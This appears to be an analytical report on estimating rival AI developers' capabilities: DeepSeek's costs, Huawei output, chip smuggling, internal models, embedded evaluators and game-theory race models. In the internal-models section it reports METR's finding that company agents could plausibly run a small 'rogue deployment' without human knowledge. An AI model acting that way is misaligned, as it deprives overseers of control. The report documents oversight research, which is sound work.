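6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2.66 million chip-hours, this comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's peak speed at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. DeepSeek therefore didn't need a hidden cluster to do the training it described, and Epoch thought the published chip time was, if anything, high for such a model.

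The figure left out most of the cost of becoming a company that can train V3. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", NBC New York reported. (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes.) A rental price for chips also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster.

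Early readers had good reason to be impressed. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that a developer could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, and noted that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. That cost was for a single training run. By the time Nvidia's share price fell in late January 2025, many people had attached it to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, and were treating it as the price of competing with American companies. TechSpot still described the figure as R1's claimed cost when reporting that the true cost was $1.6 billion.

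The $1.6 billion is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, of what all the servers available to DeepSeek cost to buy. SemiAnalysis put the cost of operating them at another $944 million. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had ordered many more H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia also made for China. DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, which also uses them for trading. SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own model of the chip market for details, so outsiders can't easily check the counts.

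Both figures could be right. Renting 20,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million, or 63 times the published cost of training V3. A company with that many chips could train V3 in 55 days on a tenth of them and use the rest to run experiments, train other models and serve customers.

The 50,000-chip total that TechSpot repeated from SemiAnalysis is also easy to misread. If 20,000 were H100s and H800s, the other 30,000 would have been mostly H20s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so 30,000 of them add about 4,500 H100-equivalents. The whole stock would then be equivalent to fewer than 25,000 H100s, about half the 50,000 H100s that commentators spoke of.

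A developer that mistook $6 million for DeepSeek's whole cost would expect dozens of new rivals and underestimate DeepSeek's resources. One that wrongly took $1.6 billion as proof that DeepSeek had lied would overlook a real gain in efficiency, and might expect export controls to hold the company back more than they did.

### Huawei's output

Huawei designs the Ascend chips that Chinese developers use when they can't get Nvidia's. Estimates of its output depend on which scarce part the analyst counts. SemiAnalysis counted dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. According to The Decoder, the firm estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. It also believed that Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In its own account of the forecast, SemiAnalysis expected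 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that dies would no longer limit production.

In September 2026, Epoch AI counted memory instead. An advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the die, and China makes little of it. Epoch's estimate for 2025 was 800,000 chips, almost the same as the SemiAnalysis projection. For 2026 its median was 1.5 million, which it built up from four sources:

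| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower type that is easier to get |
| 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

When memory is short, analysts who count dies will overestimate the number of usable chips, because dies without memory are useless. They can count memory instead, but their total will be too low if they miss some of what Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled.

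Published numbers can also look similar when they measure different things. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* passed on a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. The main Ascend chips contain two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 was nearly twice that plan, which Bloomberg had reported a year earlier. Epoch notes that the Wall Street Journal has since reported an expected 1.5 million chips, so the change looks like a real upward revision. Half of the 1.5 million chips have the slower memory.

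An observer who compared only the number of chips Huawei and Nvidia make would badly overestimate Huawei. In 2026 Huawei should make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but Epoch converts its output into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's into 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's range. Even 4% is probably too high, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of each chip.

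### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. It first listed cases from indictments and press investigations in which chips had left legitimate supply chains. The chips in these cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The median estimate from this method was 530,000.

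The total depends most on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch used a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the same cases by 10% instead of 80% makes the total eight times larger. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the list. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. If those chips turn up elsewhere, the list will shrink by more than a third.

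Epoch's other method estimates sales in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and journalists can talk to the sellers. Epoch multiplied an estimated number of sellers by an estimated volume for each, then added an allowance for buyers who deal with smugglers directly. Both estimates are uncertain, so their product is even more uncertain. The median was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

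Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, and from ChinaTalk. Epoch compares all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
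| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its seller method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller sells, the error probably affects all three. Epoch's totals are higher mainly because it thinks more of the smuggled chips were new, fast models.

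Trade records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may already be on the list. Still, the discrepancy suggests the lowest estimates of smuggling are too low.

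Ordinary mistakes can distort chip counts as much as smuggling can. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's chips twice in its database of chip owners. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China, which it added to the database two weeks later.

Future supply depends heavily on policy. In January 2026 the US government began to review licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, probably more than smugglers had delivered in total. An analyst in early 2026 who extended the smuggling trend and ignored legal sales could have greatly underestimated China's future computing power. Counting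 every permitted chip as sold could have led to an overestimate, since China's government had already restricted purchases of the H20.

### From chips to training runs

Suppose one Chinese developer could gather between 5% and 20% of all the smuggled chips and train a model on them for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The shares are made up for illustration. The last column compares each run with the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3's main stage of training.

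| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share in one run | Chips in the run | Chip-hours | Size relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 5% | 14,500 | 31 million | 12 times |
| 660,000 | 10% | 66,000 | 143 million | 54 times |
| 1.6 million | 20% | 320,000 | 691 million | 260 times |

The largest run is 22 times the size of the smallest. Uncertainty about the number of chips contributes a factor of 5.5, and uncertainty about how many of them one company can gather contributes the other factor of four.

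The range is narrower for China as a whole, because smuggled chips are only part of the supply. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that is right, smuggling brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, so the high figure is 1.9 times the low one. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, the uncertainty about smuggling alone equals about eight months of growth, which is as long as CAISI's estimate of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier.

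Computing power also doesn't determine capability. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours on Llama 3.1 as DeepSeek did on V3, yet Willison found that V3's benchmark scores were comparable to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024. Better methods and distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. But a country's chips may be of little use for training one large model. Many of the Chinese sellers journalists interviewed dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, so some of the smuggled computing power probably sits in small clusters. Developers also need chips to run their models for customers. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

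Estimates based on inputs are most useful for ruling things out. A developer with only 5,000 chips can't have trained a model in the past three months that needed 100 million chip-hours. But a rival with enough chips for such a model hasn't necessarily trained one.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, studied internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

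METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the models were already doing significant engineering work. Where progress was easy to check, as in finding security weaknesses or rewriting existing software, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

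These findings make internal models relevant to safety whether or not anyone outside can buy them. They don't show how many months internal models are ahead of released ones, which is what a rival would need to know. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later METR study of one company, came closer to answering that question. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times that pace.

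Three of the models were still unreleased when METR published the report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. A rival that followed only Anthropic's releases would have missed up to four months of Anthropic's progress.

It would also have underestimated Anthropic's speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up with the release of its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 times because it included newer unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change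 in pace, but that the internal results made that reading untenable.

The speed-up is less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, so an analyst who counted Anthropic's chips would have missed most of the change.

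Release dates can overstate or understate a lead. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese developer finishes and releases an equally capable one in June. The release dates show a one-month lead, but the American developer was five months ahead. If the American developer instead releases its model as soon as it is finished in January, and the Chinese developer finishes an equal model in February but holds it until June, the release dates show a five-month lead when the true lead was one month. Analysts who correct for American delays, as ChinaTalk does, assume that Chinese developers hold their models for less time. That may well be true, but nobody has examined Chinese companies' unreleased models as METR examined Anthropic's.

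### Evaluators inside the companies

The most developed remedy is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a model's final version, shortly before release, arrive too late to see the risks of internal use. Evaluators who stay through training can see which models a company has built and how it uses them.

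On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

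OpenAI has agreed to something narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, and in November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with four organisations. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will examine training.

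These assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The employee-like access Altman described is still only a promise, as are the outside audits that other major developers agreed to in a voluntary White House accord in September.

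Even full access doesn't give rivals a clear view. Anthropic removed from the November report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but says that a full account could become a roadmap for others. The public has METR's judgement that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, without much of the reasoning behind it. Rivals that distrust METR have little evidence to check, and any that believe the estimate may decide to speed up.

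### Reporting, inspections and exchanges

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries can inform state officials, but they do little to correct what one company believes about another, because they cover risk rather than how far ahead a developer is, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

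Checks on chips are piecemeal. Nvidia found that chips may be missing by counting the servers in Megaspeed's data centres, but the count can't show where any missing chips went. Inspections can also fail. Nvidia had to inspect the installation of one $120 million order because of its size, yet Epoch still counts the chips among those allegedly smuggled. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk proposes a "know your customer" scheme to identify who uses the chips, because the US government otherwise can't tell how Chinese customers use computing power.

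Verification that two rival governments could both rely on is further off. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In their model, hidden internal capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace. Inspectors who counted every chip in a data centre would still need to know whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers.

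Britain and the United States already exchange test results, as they did for Kimi K3. An exchange between rivals would have to reveal enough about an unreleased model for the other side to believe claims about it, without revealing how to build it.

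## Game models of misjudged rivals

If two rivals exchanged reliable information about their unreleased AI systems, each would estimate the other's capability more accurately, but neither would necessarily become safer. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the best-known model of an AI race, disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In a later, more general model, the risk is usually lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Neither model includes a team that is wrong about its rival's capability.

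### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow its progress. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

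A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s₁, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s₁ − Δ. It would go only just below, because any further cut adds danger without winning anything more. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s₁ − Δ to the rival, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s₁. The rival overtakes if:

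s₁ − Δ > (1 − e)s₁, or equivalently s₁ > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses:

s₁ = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and justify it in words. With e = 0.5, a leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. A leader 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. A leader at least 0.5 ahead can take every precaution.

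The follower chooses s₁ − Δ, which makes its score equal to the leader's, and the leader wins ties. If the leader took any more care, it would lose. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare situations in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. In each case they draw the capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability affect the result more than skimping on safety does.

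When two teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(2e). If µ/(2e) is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

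A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take large risks and strong ones take small risks. When both capabilities are public, the leader uses the formula Δ/e. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
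| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would change the result. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut them. If teams also learn about their rivals, even a strong team has a reason to cut corners when its rival is close.

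Public information isn't always worse than private information, as the first row shows. Private information leads to high risk only when both teams are weak, since otherwise the stronger and more careful team wins. Public information leads to high risk whenever the two teams are close. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information.

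Armstrong and colleagues thought that assuming a team does not know its own capability came close to describing AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. The assumption is less natural for a developer that can measure how much each new model improves on the last.

### Races with an element of luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a minutely higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the result depend partly on luck, with an equation much like the one that CAISI uses for test scores:

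P = σ(m(k₁ − k₂))

Here P is the first state's chance of winning, k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores (capability minus safety), and σ is the logistic function. Decisiveness, m, sets how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, both states have an even chance whatever they do. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'.

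Disclosure eases competition between states that turn out to be far apart in capability, because the follower has little chance of winning and the leader has less to fear. But it leads close rivals to cut safety. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness.

The case of two states that know they are exactly level shows why. Near a tie, lowering safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by ε × m/4, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. As before, the cut also adds ε/2 in danger. Both states therefore choose a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, they choose 0.22 when m = 10, 0.44 when m = 5, and full safety when m is about 2.2 or lower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, two level teams take no precautions.

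Luck therefore makes the worst result of disclosure much less dangerous, but it reduces danger less when states know only their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, in that situation, safety rises more slowly as decisiveness falls, and a weak state that gambles is also more likely to win. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is the most dangerous situation when m is above about 6, and private information is the most dangerous below that. Ignorance of all capabilities is never riskier than private information.

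Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows how to build a technology and high when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, though they say decisiveness is hard to quantify. Frontier AI has some of both features, since each AI system builds on the previous one but developers can't be sure which new training methods will work. In a plain-language summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI companies published their results and still invested significantly in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

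### A leader that is wrong about its rival

The players in both models are uncertain but not biased. If µ is 1, a state with a capability of 0.6 that knows nothing about its rival's capability believes it has a 60% chance of being the more capable. Over many such races, it would be the more capable about 60% of the time. A player in these models can't consistently overestimate its rivals, the way Qian says many American observers overestimate China.

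In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), which models contests outside AI, competitors can gain from overrating their own capability, depending on the rewards, the losses from conflict and how uncertain they are about their opponents.

The following example extends Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model and is new here, not a result from any of these papers. Enmity is 0.5. The leader misjudges the gap and applies the usual formula to its mistaken estimate. The rival knows the true gap and can see how much safety the leader has chosen.

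| True gap | Gap the leader believes | Leader's safety | Winner | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Rival | About 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | Rival | About 86% |

In the second row, the leader overestimates its rival and cuts safety from 0.6 to 0.2. This doubles the risk of disaster, and the leader would have won the race without the cut.

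In the fourth row, the leader underestimates its rival and chooses 0.6. The rival would receive 0.3 by staying behind, but it can overtake with a safety level just under 0.5 and receive almost 0.5. The leader loses, and the risk falls from 80% to about 50%. The leader is still better off by its own standards, because it receives half of the rival's 0.5, or 0.25, compared with 0.2 if it had judged the gap correctly and won. The leader took more care than it would have if it had known the truth, which let the rival take more care too.

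Underestimating a rival doesn't always reduce risk. In the last row, the leader's error is small, so it is only slightly more careful than it should be. That still lets the rival overtake, but the rival has to go down to 0.14 to do so. With these payoffs, risk falls only if the believed gap is more than 1 + e times the true one, which here means more than 0.15.

The result in the fourth row also depends on whether the rival notices that the leader is relaxed. If it doesn't, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, the usual follower's choice for a gap of 0.1. It then wins but gives up far more safety than it needed to, and the risk is 90% instead of about 50%. The second row doesn't depend on what the rival notices, because at a safety level of 0.2 the leader wins whatever the rival does. So in this model, the harm from overestimating a rival is more certain than the benefit from underestimating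 one.

The follower can also misjudge the gap. If the true gap is 0.3 but the follower thinks it is 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and a leader that sees this has to lower its safety from 0.6 to 0.4 to stay ahead. The risk rises from 40% to 60%. If the follower instead thinks a true gap of 0.1 is 0.3, it chooses 0.3, which lets the leader raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk falls from 80% to 60%. A follower that overestimates its rival therefore makes the race safer, whereas the same error by the leader makes it more dangerous.

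Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information compares knowledge with unbiased ignorance, so correcting a false belief can still reduce risk. A leader that thinks its lead is 0.1 when it is 0.3 would halve the risk of disaster if it learned the truth. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues, without a formal model, that misjudging how close a race is could push a project's leaders into taking dangerous risks. It recommends devoting significant intelligence resources to measuring Chinese progress. In the example, that would help a leader that overestimates its rival, but it could make a complacent leader more reckless.

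### Changing the assumptions

The size of these effects, and in one case their direction, depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The next table recalculates the effects of the two main mistakes, changing one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the disaster risk with a correct belief, then with the mistaken one. In every row except the last, the rival knows the true gap and responds in its own best interest.

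| Version of the race | True gap 0.3, believed 0.1 | True gap 0.1, believed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% → 80% | 80% → 50% |
| Partly luck (m = 10) | 41% → 57% | 58% → 42% |
| Winner gives away half the prize | 0% → 60% | 60% → 10% |
| Disaster harms only the team that causes it | 20% → 40% | 40% → 30% |
| Each extra unit of safety costs more | 37% → 63% | 63% → 45% |
| Rival takes no precautions | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% |

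With decisiveness at 10, luck also affects who wins. Each mistake then changes the risk by about 16 percentage points, so most of the asymmetry disappears. A leader that underestimates its rival still has a 48% chance of winning, down from 60%, instead of losing for certain. Small underestimates also stop being dangerous, because falling slightly behind no longer guarantees that the rival wins.

The original model has a single winner, but competition among AI companies may not. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the market in each round in proportion to their speed, so a developer that slips into second place still earns money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) keeps Armstrong and colleagues' race but has the winner donate part of its profits to good causes. If the teams value the donations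 as much as their own profits, giving away half has the same effect on their choices as halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. This makes the race safer in every case, but the leader's safety level is now Δ/0.25, so an error about the gap Δ changes that level twice as much, until the level reaches its maximum.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which only one state wins the prize but the loser's safety still affects the overall risk. Each state then receives less of the benefit from its own precautions, so states generally take fewer of them. The total risk rises as the loser's share of it grows, even though some weak states take more care.

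The original model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) places the risk only on the developer that ignores precautions. If a disaster harms only the winner and the loser still receives 1 − e, the follower has less to gain from a reckless attempt to overtake, and the leader's safety level becomes 1 − e + Δ. Misjudging the gap by 0.2 then changes the leader's safety level by 0.2, half as much as in the original model.

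**Speed lost to safety.** The first precautions may slow a developer only slightly, and the last ones much more. The fifth row represents this by making the score c − s² instead of c − s. Both effects keep their direction but shrink by about a third. Some precautions don't slow a developer, so it has no reason to drop them however close it thinks its rival is.

Governments may also have only a few options. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can only pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe victory. When the states are nearly equal and fear losing the race more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. When one has a clear lead, under some conditions it pauses while the other races to catch up. As with a company deciding whether to run a two-month test,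 a mistaken estimate of the gap changes the decision only if it puts the gap on the wrong side of a threshold. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on perceptions rather than reality, but they apply this to how bad states think losing control of AI would be, not to a rival's capability.

**Equally careful rivals.** This assumption matters most. When the leader underestimates its rival in the original example, the rival uses the extra room to be safer, because it fears a disaster as much as the leader does. In the last row, the rival takes no precautions, but the leader still expects an ordinary opponent. A leader that correctly believes it is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 and loses, and the rival is certain to cause a disaster. If the leader wrongly believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses 0.2 and wins, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Overestimating the rival's capability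 partly makes up for underestimating its recklessness. A leader that knew both its true lead and the rival's recklessness would do better still, since it could win with a safety level of 0.3.

This gives some support to developers who say they must win because their competitors are careless, but only if their competitors are in fact careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may weigh disasters more heavily than autocracies. They also find that a state takes fewer precautions against a rival that cares less about disaster. A leader that wrongly believes its rival is reckless would therefore cut safety even if it estimated the capability gap correctly.

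In every version in the table, each team chooses its safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that Armstrong and colleagues' race is static, so teams can't watch a rival or coordinate with it over time. Models with an observation delay are designed to study these behaviors.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information race, a wider gap never increases the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) reaches a different conclusion by letting the race unfold over time. Two states advance at random through three levels of knowledge. In every period, each state can hold off, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, which is risky, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can't cause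 a disaster.

In one numerical example, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a 1% chance if it deploys a version one level below that. A follower at the first level therefore faces the higher risk if it deploys the basic version, but could deploy an equally capable version at the lower risk if it reached the second level. However, it has only a 1% chance of advancing in each period, so the leader may well win while it waits.

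The follower's choice depends on enmity and on how well the basic version works. If enmity is moderate, or the basic version has little chance of success, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the basic version is reasonably effective, the follower deploys it at once, so the risk is higher while it is behind. The leader may also deploy a riskier version, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. At very low enmity, both states can wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk in either case.

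Enmity could therefore change the effect of overestimating a rival. Consider a leader at the second level that wrongly thinks the follower has already caught up. At moderate enmity, it may deploy a weaker version when it would otherwise have waited, which adds risk. At high enmity, it may deploy the weaker version instead of rushing out the most powerful one, which reduces risk. This is an inference from the strategies that Stafford and colleagues describe. They don't analyse a mistaken leader, who could also misjudge what the follower will do next.

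Emery-Xu and colleagues nonetheless cite a 2021 version of this work for the claim that a state that overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk above its level under complete information. Later in the same article, they say that the model assumes everyone knows the states' capabilities. This assumption is explicit in the 2022 draft, where each state observes both knowledge levels at the start of every period. No state in such a model can overestimate its rival, so the claim can't be one of the model's results. The claim is plausible, and the worked example above supports it for a leader facing an equally careful rival, but it isn't derived in any of the three models.

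## Game models of progress that rivals see late

A company can speed up its research months before anyone outside sees a better model. If two companies have agreed to go slowly, this delay gives each a chance to cheat and a reason to suspect that the other already has. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this problem in two 2026 papers that model two companies over time, which one-shot models can't do. In both papers, companies that would prefer to slow down together may race anyway.

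### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to a maximum of 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the level of AI that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time, with hazard rate λ, and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that pace move along the threshold at speed g and take no risk.

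Before a disaster, a firm earns e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r. If the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold, two firms that start level on the threshold can expect these total profits, measured in units of their current profit:

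Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes both firms to the hazard. When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth outweighs the risk, so both firms race. They do so even though racing forever under a constant hazard eventually makes disaster certain, because they care only about profits and expect to earn enough first. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace.

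When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, a leader prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the risk it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. Pacing is then an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not.

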